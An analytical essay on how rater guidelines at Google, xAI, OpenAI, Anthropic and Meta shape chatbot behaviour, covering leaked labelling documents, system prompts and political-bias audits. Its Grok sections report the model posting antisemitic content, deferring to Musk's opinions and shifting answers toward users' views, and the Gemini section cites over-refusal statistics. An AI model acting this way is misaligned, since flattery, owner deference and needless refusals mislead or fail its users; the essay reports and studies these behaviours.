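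Halving the time raters have does not necessarily halve the value of their labels. Time pressure matters most when raters who run out of time all fall back on the same shortcut. Suppose that each of two answers makes ten factual claims, that one claim in one of the answers is false, and that checking one claim from each answer takes three minutes. In 30 minutes a rater can check every claim and will always find the error. In 15 minutes the rater will find it half the time. A rater who otherwise guesses will still choose the accurate answer 75% of the time, which is enough to teach a model to favour accuracy. But if the false answer is more polished, a rater who otherwise chooses the more polished answer will choose the accurate one only 50% of the time, and the reward gap will be zero.

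Ten interviews are a small sample when Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, according to one estimate reported by The Nation (2025). Workers in a dispute over pay and conditions also have reason to focus on problems. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a larger survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found similar complaints. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey was not limited to GlobalLogic workers. It probably shares some of the interviews' bias, because a union that organises these workers helped to run it.

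GlobalLogic's raters also held consensus meetings to settle disagreements. These meetings can help raters apply Google's guidelines, since a rater who has missed a recent change will hear about it from a colleague. But they also remove the independence that makes a majority of three more reliable than any one rater. If two raters defer to the third, the agreed rating looks unanimous but is no more reliable than the third rater's own. NVIDIA could see when its raters' independent scores were far apart, but when raters settle their differences in a meeting, Google may never learn that its guideline was ambiguous.

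### Hateful material that the user supplies

The Guardian also described a document from April 2025 that changed what raters should count as a violation. It was no longer a violation for the model to repeat hateful or sexually explicit material that the user had supplied.

The change clearly helps someone like a forum moderator, who might paste in an abusive message and ask which phrases break the forum's rules. A useful answer has to quote some of those phrases, but a rater who must mark every slur as a violation will push the model towards refusing. However, the new rule depends on where the words came from and apparently not on what the user wants them for. It also leaves raters with awkward borderline cases, such as a translation of an abusive message, which repeats the content in entirely new words.

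Google told The Guardian that its policy on hate speech had not changed, which could refer to either of two public texts. *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* covers what the chatbot should produce, and *Our approach* says that Google is training Gemini to follow those guidelines, so the guidelines are the nearest thing to a published specification on this subject. They say that Gemini "should not generate outputs" that dehumanise people on the basis of a protected characteristic, and that context matters, including educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. They do not mention material that the user supplied. If "generate" means only writing something new, the April rule fits the guidelines, but if it covers anything that appears in Gemini's answer, the rule creates an exception that the public text lacks.

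The other text, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dated 17 December, governs users and forbids them to generate or distribute content that facilitates hatred. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that this revision introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. But Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) had a similar exception only for sexually explicit content, not for hatred. The revision may have only written down exceptions that Google was already making informally.

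Two invented requests show how these texts differ. In one, a user pastes in a racist joke and asks Gemini to repeat it with the spelling corrected, ready to send to a colleague. In the other, a novelist asks Gemini to write a speech for a bigoted character.

| Text | Whose conduct it covers | Racist joke from the user | Bigoted character's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| User policy, 2023 | Users | Forbidden | No artistic exception for hateful content |
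| User policy, December 2024 | Users | Forbidden, with no obvious ground for an exception | Google may allow it as art |
| Gemini app guidelines | Gemini | Depends on what "generate" means | Artistic context counts in its favour |
| Rater rule, April 2025 | Gemini, as raters judge it | Not a violation | The rule gives no help, because Gemini wrote the words |

The user policy and the rater rule can be consistent, because a user may break Google's terms in a conversation where Gemini's answer breaks no rule. In that sense, Google's statement may be accurate. But the same answer could count as a violation in March and be acceptable in May, and a model trained on raters' labels would learn from that change even if the policy stayed the same.

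Google also concentrated on reducing refusals when it developed Gemini 2.5. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its Gemini Team reports that the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests. In automated tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 12.7% fewer policy violations in English text than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but scored 13.2% lower on helpfulness and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.8% higher than 1.5 Pro on helpfulness, while its violations in English text fell by only 0.9%.

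A rule that lets Gemini quote the user's words would fit this aim, though the figures cannot show that the rule contributed to it. The team's review found that the remaining violations were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. These requests are more like the novelist's request than the pasted joke.

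### Whether the ratings train Gemini

All of this matters less if raters' work doesn't affect the model. In December 2024 Google told Engadget that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help the company measure how well its systems work. In September 2025 it told The Guardian that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The first statement might have been a stock reply about Search, where "algorithms" usually means the ranking system. The added "models" makes that explanation less plausible and suggests that Google meant the statement to cover Gemini.

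Yet Google has said that human ratings play a part in training Gemini. In *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, two Google executives wrote that evaluators assess answers and suggest improvements, and that this feedback "becomes part of the Gemini learning process". *Gemma* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models based on Gemini research, states that Google collected pairs of preferences from human raters and trained a reward function on them with the Bradley–Terry formula, "similarly to Gemini".

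In *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini Team describes two sources of reward for safety training. One is a reward model trained on human preferences, which people often give by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The other is a critic, a model that grades answers against a written rubric. People also revise some of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. GlobalLogic's super raters say they compare and revise answers.

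None of these documents mentions GlobalLogic, however, so Google's statement could be literally true. GlobalLogic's raters might only measure Gemini while people at other vendors produce the training data. Turing, another vendor, advertises data for supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on its marketing page *Enhancing Google Gemini with reasoning and coding capabilities*. If GlobalLogic's raters only measure Gemini, the no-skipping rule would affect it only through decisions about which version to keep or release.

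Another possibility is that GlobalLogic's ratings train the reward model and Google does not regard this as a direct effect. If so, the public would learn almost nothing from Google's statement, because it would be true of practically every developer that uses RLHF, since ratings reach the chat model only through the reward model.

The distinction may instead be between ratings and rewritten answers. Google's statement covers "the ratings they provide", but super raters also correct answers, and a correction is not a rating. A corrected answer adds little to a model's score, although Google could use it as a reference when testing later models. Its more natural use is as an example for supervised fine-tuning, where it would affect a model more directly than anything else raters produce.

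It seems most likely that some GlobalLogic projects helped to train Gemini and others only measured it. Those that asked only for scores are probably among the latter. But it is hard to see why Google would pay people with doctorates to rewrite answers if none of the rewriting went into training. Even scores collected only for measurement can shape a model over time. Google has built automatic evaluators that imitate human preferences, and for *Gemma* it used a large model as an automatic rater to help choose training settings. If human scores helped to build such an evaluator, they would continue to have an influence after the raters had left.

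Raters cannot establish whether Google used their ratings to train the model or to test it. They see a prompt, two answers and a form to fill in, and the form could look the same in either case. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 36% of respondents believed that they were training AI to replace their own jobs, but their belief is not evidence of how their data was used.

### The precedent of Google Search

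Google has long made the same kind of statement about its Search raters. It publishes the guidelines they use to judge a page's quality and whether it meets the searcher's need, and website owners study those guidelines closely.

Pandu Nayak of Google testified in the antitrust case against the company about RankEmbed, a system that turns search queries and pages into lists of numbers so that it can match them by meaning even when they share no words. According to PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy*, RankEmbed uses 70 days of search logs and scores from human quality raters. Search Engine Roundtable published the same description from a court document in September 2025, the same month The Guardian published Google's statement about Gemini.

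For Search, the word "directly" at least reassures website owners that one rater's low score will not push their pages down the results. That worry does not apply to Gemini, where the rated answer may never appear again, so it is less clear what "directly" is meant to rule out. The Search case shows that Google has used this kind of wording about ratings that helped to train a model, but it does not prove that Google trains Gemini on GlobalLogic's ratings.

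Outsiders can also check less for Gemini than for Search. Anyone can read the Search guidelines and compare Google's results with them. For Gemini, Google publishes the policy but not the raters' instructions. For its *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on what they disclose, Stanford CRFM asked Google what instructions it gives the people who produce its data. Google answered that it follows industry guidance, which includes giving workers "verified instructions and/or training materials", but did not provide them, and it scored zero. It also refused to name its main sources of new human data, arguing that such details could help attackers manipulate its training data.

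Google has continued to use human preferences in training since then. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated in July, also lists human-preference data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, which by then included Gemini 3.5 Flash. The summary does not name GlobalLogic or any other ratings vendor. GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 of its Google raters in 2025. Google has not said how much of the newer preference data came from those who stayed, or whether the no-skipping rule still applies to them.

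## xAI's instructions to Grok tutors and what Grok did

Outsiders can compare instructions with behaviour more closely for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, than for Gemini. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on the training document for xAI's raters, whom the company calls tutors, and printed several of its worked examples in full. xAI has also published many of Grok's system prompts, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation, which changes its answers without retraining. Journalists and researchers have since measured Grok's political answers several times.

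### Ten principles and some graded answers

Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. Five workers said new tutors had to review the training document, which xAI was still using in early 2025. The document listed ten principles for rating answers. Grok should respect human life, be unbiased, treat personal freedom as a guiding principle, be witty when appropriate, uphold freedom of speech, and be insightful with as little equivocation as possible. It should not follow popular narratives uncritically, moralise, "bullshit or gaslight", or impersonate Musk unless asked.

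Few people would object to most of these, but they give tutors little help in judging particular answers. Two tutors who both want Grok to be unbiased can still disagree about whether a given answer is biased.

xAI also told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It defined wokeness as being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues", especially racial and social justice, and then called it "a breeding ground for bias". The definition is of little help in spotting a bad answer, since a woke answer, so defined, is one that attends to important facts. A more practical rule listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless prompted. These included what xAI called "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, and "activism" on politics and climate. A tutor can apply that rule just by checking whether the user raised the subject.

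The graded samples define "unbiased" more precisely. In each one, xAI analysed an answer from Grok and rated it either a "shining example" or a violation of the company's principles.

| Question | Grok's answer | xAI's rating and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Is it possible to be racist against white people? | Yes. However, racism is often systemic, and its effects on marginalised groups may differ. | Violation. The answer gave a subjective view without evidence, and "however" undermined what should have been "a hard yes". |
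| What is the US government doing about the border crisis? | A list of five kinds of measure, ending with the government's commitment to a humane approach. | Violation. The answer left out the government's critics. |
| What is your opinion on "Disney's diversity quota"? | Grok has no personal opinions, but the quota could help to create meaningful representation. | Violation. The answer discussed characters and stories instead of the workforce, and gave an opinion after disclaiming any. |
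| How do you define a Black person, and what is your opinion on the "one-drop rule"? | A definition by ancestry and appearance, then a history of the rule, which Grok called antiquated and a means of discrimination. | Shining example. The answer was comprehensive and well reasoned. |

xAI's two reasons for rejecting the answer about white people would lead to different labels in the next case. If the fault was missing evidence, a tutor should accept the same caveat with a good source attached. If the fault was the caveat itself, no source would save it. xAI called the word "however" the key indicator, which points tutors towards the second reading. The praised answer on the one-drop rule also had no sources for its claim about discrimination.

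Grok failed the border sample for giving too few viewpoints and the racism sample partly for adding one. A list of measures answered the border question, because the user had asked only what the government was doing. This weakens a possible defence of the document, that a question about policy needs some criticism while a yes-or-no question deserves a plain answer. It is fairer to fault the final sentence of Grok's border answer, which vouched for the government's good intentions.

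The Disney sample is the most ambiguous. Claiming to have no opinion and then offering one is a fault regardless of one's view of diversity quotas. "Quota" also suggests hiring, so asking for something about the workforce was reasonable. A tutor could learn a politically neutral lesson from this sample, or that Grok should not praise diversity policies. To rule out the second lesson, xAI could have added an answer that claimed to have no opinion and then attacked the quota, and rated that a violation too. The samples that Business Insider printed include no such counterpart, though its reporters may have picked the most contentious samples.

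Other samples were less partisan than the document's comments about wokeness might suggest. When asked whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would cause more harm, Grok was supposed to explain that misgendering can be "hurtful and disrespectful" but that the scale of harm is very different.

### Political neutrality, images and conversation

Late in 2024 xAI started a project on what it called "political neutrality", two people with knowledge of it told Business Insider. Tutors wrote questions to challenge Grok on issues such as feminism, socialism and gender identity, and fine-tuned its responses. They trained it to watch for creeping political correctness, such as using the term LGBTQ+ unprompted. They also trained it to encourage openness to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories, and to give less weight to avoiding offence.

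The choice of questions can bias a model even when every correction is fair. Suppose a model gives 60 answers slanted to the left and 40 slanted to the right. If tutors test only the subjects where they expect a left-wing slant, they may correct all 60 and leave the 40 alone, and the model then leans right. xAI could reply that chatbots start out leaning left, so most of the answers that need correcting are left-leaning. Even so, the project's neutrality would depend on xAI also looking for errors in the other direction, and the three reported subjects give little sign that it did.

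In Project Aurora, which began in November 2024, tutors saw eight AI-generated pictures for each prompt and picked at least two that matched it best. Six tutors said they had reviewed hundreds of images involving Donald Trump, Musk and Kamala Harris. Four of xAI's ten example images were explicitly political, including one that showed George Soros, a donor to liberal causes, in hell. xAI told the workers that the images came from users' requests on X, Musk's social network. If tutors judged only how well a picture matched the request, their choices would have taught the model to follow instructions, including partisan ones, but not necessarily to prefer one party.

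xAI also used a vendor. Scale AI's exposed files included material for Project Xylophone, which Scale ran for xAI with 700 conversation prompts. Prompts alone reveal what a model practised on, but not which answers its raters preferred.

### The tutors

Four workers told Business Insider that xAI's methods seemed to heavily prioritize right-wing beliefs. One of them described the general idea as "training the MAGA version of ChatGPT", and thought xAI had designed its tutor training to filter out people with more left-leaning views. If xAI did that, it would have affected even how tutors judged questions that no instruction covered, because they rely on their own preferences there.

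A worker with earlier experience in the industry disagreed, saying "really it's just very normal work". Otto Kässi, a former University of Oxford researcher who has studied data annotation, saw the approach as a way for Grok to stand out from other chatbots. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, said he would be surprised if other large companies explicitly told annotators to let a chatbot be open to conspiracy theories.

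The workers may have been describing different things. Grading sample answers is ordinary, and so is overriding a rater's judgment, as Meta did in its safety guides. Tutors also had to flag defamation, copyrighted material and leaks of personal information, as raters at any developer might. But the political aim looks unusual, at least among the instructions that have leaked.

Many tutors were xAI's own employees, whereas the raters described earlier mostly worked through vendors. Scale tried to hide its clients' names from contractors, but xAI's employees knew they were working on Grok and could read Musk's complaints about its answers on X. Those complaints could influence their ratings even if no guide mentioned them.

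The workforce has changed considerably since the document leaked. The tutor team had about 1,500 workers and contractors in September 2025, when xAI deactivated the accounts of at least nine of the team's senior staff, according to Futurism's *Fire in the Hole*. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Musk had merged xAI with his rocket company, SpaceX. That year xAI began recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians as tutors, but it had paused hiring specialists by early June, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Days later an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet service took over the team, which still had hundreds of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). xAI's job advertisement for an *Onboarding & Training Specialist* to guide new tutors lists experience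 of training contractors as a preference, so the team probably still includes contractors.

In August 2026 Musk told SpaceX's staff that they would be "the parents of the AI". Hong (2026) reports in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that Musk said Grok would train on the "sum total" of SpaceX's information and inherit the employees' "thoughts and ideas and beliefs". SpaceX has not explained which information it will use. If the plan includes engineers' ordinary documents, Grok will learn from text they wrote for other purposes, without any rater instructions.

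### What "truth-seeking" leaves open

Musk's stated aim is "a maximum truth-seeking AI", and xAI repeated this aim in Grok's system prompts. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias, reproduces a system prompt for Grok 4. The prompt allowed Grok to ignore a user's attempt to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question and to pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

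Much of the tutor document covers questions that a commitment to truth does not settle, such as whether Grok should make jokes or mention Islamophobia when nobody has asked. Other parts are sensible interpretations of that commitment. For example, xAI told tutors to avoid answers claiming that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not".

In a few places, though, the document conflicts with the aim of truth-seeking. In the border sample, xAI criticised Grok for not "giving different viewpoints equal value". That would be truth-seeking only if the viewpoints were equally sound, and it also contradicts xAI's rule about both sides. In the racism sample, xAI never claimed that the caveat was false, so a tutor who followed that sample would mark down a true qualification as readily as a false one. Tutors on these projects had the samples in front of them, so their labels would probably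 have followed the samples where these conflicted with that aim.

The neutrality project is harder to classify. Keeping an open mind about unproven ideas is compatible with seeking truth if Grok also reports how weak the evidence is. But the "conspiracy" voice mode that xAI added in February 2025 looks more like entertainment, since it encouraged users to chat about how the moon landing was staged.

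### Changes to the system prompt

Several of Grok's best-known failures in 2025 came soon after xAI rewrote its system prompt.

In February users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*.

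Over the July 4 holiday weekend, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The instruction required such claims to be "well substantiated", and another line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Willison initially guessed that these lines were the root of the problem, but he also quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a system prompt update. Bicking has a point, because a prompt can only draw out behaviour that training has made possible, and most people would not read permission to be politically incorrect as an invitation to praise Hitler.

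xAI's own explanation blamed a different line, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line is missing from the history of prompts xAI had published. So even a developer that publishes its prompts may be running different ones.

No known instruction explains what Grok 4 did later that month. When users asked it "What do you think?", it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. According to the xAI statement that Willison reproduces, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was made by xAI and should align itself with the company. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme from the earlier incident in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompts to stop both behaviours. Tutors had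 instructions that Grok should not impersonate Musk, but these did not cover deferring to his opinions.

### Measuring the prompt's effect

The New York Times tested how much the prompts mattered by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports, for example, that Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the May 16 prompt, but answered under the July 6 prompt that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

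According to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, xAI's updates had by July 11 moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These results are better evidence of cause than the incidents are, because the reporters deliberately varied the prompt. If the underlying model stayed the same, the prompt explains the differences.

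Grok moved left on social issues, where xAI's tutor document and neutrality project had concentrated their warnings about bias. This suggests that xAI could not reliably predict the effect of its own prompts. It does not mean that the tutors had no effect, because their past work was presumably the same under every prompt. Some corrections did go the way Musk wanted. WUSF (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates.

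The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these editorial prompts. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If the tutors had given the model itself a strong right-wing slant, this version should have shown it. The tutors may still have moved it somewhat to the right, since it might have been further left without them. To find out, xAI would have to compare a Grok trained with the tutors' labels to one trained without them, and no such comparison is public.

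### Matches and mismatches

A model's behaviour can match its raters' instructions without being caused by them. This is a particular concern with Grok, because Musk's wishes could have shaped the tutor document, the system prompts and the choice of training data separately. In that case, the document would resemble Grok's behaviour even if tutors' labels had no effect. In June 2025, for instance, Musk asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", according to an explainer carried by CBS News, though nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the replies. According to the same explainer, AI systems as well as people can apply a developer's manual when they grade answers, so the document might have influenced Grok without tutors applying it.

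Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found that Grok 4 hardly equivocated. This fits xAI's instruction that tutors minimise equivocation, but the test's own prompt may explain it. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, asked four models to agree or disagree with 2,500 political statements and told them all to take a definite stance without hedging. Only 2.1% of Grok 4's answers were centrist, and 67.9% were extreme in one direction or the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which xAI's tutors did not work on, also gave few centrist answers (5.5%) and many extreme ones (57.8%).

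Grok's average in that test was left of centre, at 0.655 on a scale from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing). Claude Opus 4 scored 0.646 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.745. Promptfoo also concluded that Grok was unusually harsh on Musk's companies, because its average on those topics fell to 0.514, but the lower score shows only that those answers were further right, close to the centre.

The results are different for *Grokipedia*, xAI's online encyclopedia, which is written entirely by Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had four AI models, including Grok, judge its articles on members of government. The articles were biased in favour of most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and less favourable to those with socially liberal views. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example of how small the difference in wording can be. Wikipedia neutrally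 reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling the governor "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. The added phrase may well be accurate, so fact-checking alone would miss the slant.

An average can also hide differences in how Grok treats users. In Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users revealed their politics in conversation, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In July 2026, Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 85% of its answers, compared with 7% for GPT-5.5. These figures include answers that described both sides without endorsing either.

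This behaviour contradicts the principle of minimising equivocation and xAI's promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions" other systems reject. But it fits another line in the tutor document, that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". The document has so many broad principles that almost any behaviour will match one of them, so a single match is weak evidence.

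When Grok 4.3 did take a position, its answers shifted towards the user's views. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), it averaged about 4 with strongly liberal users and close to 0 with strongly conservative ones. On climate change, it averaged 9.64 out of 10, near the scientific consensus, when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. In the tutor document, xAI had told tutors to prevent Grok from confirming users' views in this way, but whatever they taught was not enough to stop it by 2026.

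Timoneda had run the same abortion script on an older model, Grok 3, in February 2026. It adapted to both liberal and conservative users, averaging 9.2 in its answers to strongly liberal ones, while the newer model adapted only to conservatives. If refusals count as 5, the overall averages barely differ, at 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would have missed the change. The direction of the change fits Musk's stated politics, but Timoneda stresses that the data cannot show why Grok changed or whether xAI intended it. Between the leak of the tutor document and these tests, xAI had released new models, recruited different kinds of tutor and replaced the people in charge of them. The instructions that tutors were following by then have not leaked.

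## What developers say about their own labelling instructions

Meta, Google and xAI did not choose to publish their instructions to raters. A few years earlier, developers had described such instructions in their research papers, sometimes frankly, because they had to explain how the training worked.

### Whose preferences the model learned

In a passage that Coyne quotes from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so indirectly to OpenAI's preferences. They wrote the labelling instructions and used a shared chat room to answer raters' questions about difficult cases.

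OpenAI also hired people who already judged answers much as its researchers did. It compared applicants' rankings of sample outputs with the researchers' own, and the researchers graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts. Coyne reports that OpenAI tended to reject anyone who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who pick the researchers' favourite 75% of the time produce a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, half the gap at 90%. Choosing raters who agree with the researchers can therefore strengthen an instruction's effect on the reward as much as writing it more clearly.

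According to the InstructGPT paper, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people who each match the researchers' choice 84% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would agree about that often. But a second group of raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another about 77% of the time. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that raters are following the researchers, because people with similar habits can agree for reasons unrelated to the labelling instructions.

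The instructions also changed between training and testing. When raters labelled training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers said they really cared about. The two orders would usually lead to the same choice, but they conflict when a user asks for something harmful. On those prompts, the model was rewarded in training for helpful answers that raters then marked down in the evaluations.

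This qualifies the claim that the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences. On harmful requests, they were aligning it to an instruction that they had written but did not fully agree with, because they had left the hard problem of when a model should refuse for later.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers and Meta's appendix

Anthropic took a different approach the same year. Its researchers said they did not want to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement with Anthropic, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

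Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on average, according to the company's paper. A worker with that score would probably have struggled to pass OpenAI's screening, though the two companies' tasks differed. More than a third of the labels were wrong if the researchers' own judgment was the standard, but if Anthropic wanted to know what other people found helpful, some of the disagreement was the information it was looking for.

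Anthropic did, however, run a Slack channel to discuss hard cases with its workers. Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers' own, though perhaps unavoidably. Advice in a chat channel is also an instruction, and it can settle cases that a written guide leaves open, so someone who obtained only the guide would miss it.

In 2023, Meta published guidelines for raters in an appendix to its Llama 2 paper. It asked the people who wrote example answers to make them informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. If a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, harmlessness took priority over being informative or helpful. Meta also listed kinds of answer to avoid, such as those that enable crime, dangerous behaviour or abuse.

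These are almost the same adjectives that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, whose raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". But OpenAI's training instructions put helpfulness first, while Meta's put harmlessness first. Two equally careful raters, one following each guide, could write opposite answers to a question about how to pick a lock. An outsider who knew only that both companies valued helpfulness, truth and harmlessness could not have predicted this, because the difference came from how each company ranked them. Two years after publishing that appendix, Meta was keeping more than 200 pages of such distinctions confidential.

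### What a rater's judgment is for

Coyne's three roles for raters help explain why these projects used such different instructions. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of raters extending the designers' judgment. In this role, the designers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong, because their own view is the only standard.

A rater who supplies evidence can be right when the designers are wrong. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a medical claim is true, or other people's views, such as whether most users would find a joke offensive. The medical question needs experts, while the question about the joke needs either a representative group or people who are good at judging what others think. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work in this category.

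Coyne calls raters who have authority a "mini-legislature", a random or representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow even when it disagrees. In jury learning, for example, a developer chooses which groups of people, and in what proportions, should decide whether a comment is toxic. Raters have this authority only if the developer consents, though its consent may be implicit in how it sets up the task.

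A small change in wording can change a rater's role. Coyne suggests that asking which answer best fits company policy invites the rater to extend that policy, while asking whether most people would find an answer offensive invites the rater to give evidence. Asking whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all invites the rater to exercise authority. A rater could judge that a crude joke breaks company policy, that most people would not mind it, and that the system should be free to tell it.

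Instructions work as a specification mainly under extension, where they supply the standard as well as the question. Suppose instead that a guide only asks raters to choose the less harmful of two answers about drugs, a blunt explanation of the risks or a refusal. If 60% of raters in one country choose the explanation, the reward gap is about 0.41 in its favour. If only 30% choose it in another country, the gap is about −0.85 (both percentages are invented). Models trained on the two sets of ratings would learn opposite preferences from the same instructions, so whoever decided where to recruit raters would have set the policy, perhaps without realising it.

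The boundary is less clear than this suggests. Designers may want the model to follow the community's standards, in which case a rater extends the designers' preferences by reporting what the community thinks. Coyne accepts this combination but considers mixing extension with authority inconsistent. A developer that selects raters who agree with it, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they deviate cannot then treat their decisions as independent.

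Coyne calls one resulting problem misattribution. It occurs when a company's public description of its labelling contradicts itself or doesn't match how the labelling works. It is worrying when a company presents its model's behaviour as the verdict of experts or the public while its own staff control the judgments through guides and gold labels. Responsibility for any harm then appears to pass to the raters, although the company has kept most of the control. Coyne likens this to "agency laundering", a term from earlier work by other philosophers.

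Extension on its own isn't misattribution. OpenAI's researchers said openly that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, so readers who disliked the result knew who was responsible. Meta's *Air Galoshes* guide, another case of extension, would involve misattribution only if Meta told the public that the model had learned from what its raters personally considered harmful. Checking for misattribution therefore requires both the guide and the public statement, and companies rarely publish the guide.

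### How the Model Spec grew out of labelling documents

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, published in May 2024, was closely related to the instructions for raters. It drew partly on documentation that OpenAI had already used for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used the draft itself in training, but intended to give it to raters. The company was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly, an approach it later developed as deliberative alignment.

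Some of OpenAI's draft reads like a rater's guide. Under its exception for "transformation tasks", a model should never refuse to translate, paraphrase, summarise or analyse material that the user has supplied. Google gave Gemini's raters a similar exception in April 2025 but did not mention it in its public guidelines. OpenAI had published its version a year earlier, and included translation, which Google's rule seemed to leave unclear. Read literally, OpenAI's exception would even cover correcting the spelling of a racist joke, but because the rule is public, people outside the company can object to it.

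The announcement of the draft also paired ideal answers with worse ones, much as xAI did for its tutors. In one pair, a user feels dizzy on standing up. The ideal answer explains several possible causes and recommends seeing a doctor if symptoms persist, while the worse one just says "You have orthostatic hypotension." A rater could fairly easily apply the same approach to other symptoms.

In another, more awkward pair of example answers, a user says that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, the model in the ideal answer says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade anyone. In the bad answer, it declines to agree and calls the claim a misconception that contradicts the evidence. OpenAI meant to show that a model should inform people without trying to change their minds, and it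 specifically asked for feedback on this principle. But a rater could easily learn from the example to prefer answers that give way when users push back, which would be close to the sycophancy that OpenAI later had to remove from GPT-4o.

Outsiders could find such problems because the text was public. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the draft because people could now tell whether strange behaviour in ChatGPT was intended or a side effect. They could tell only if the draft covered the behaviour and the company was training towards the draft.

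### An interface that leaves things out

In March 2026, OpenAI called the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and explained how staff write it. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and dozens of people have contributed text. Much of the work is what OpenAI calls translation, in which staff make existing decisions about behaviour and safety simpler and more consistent. Internal documents therefore still shape some of the public Spec, as they did in 2024.

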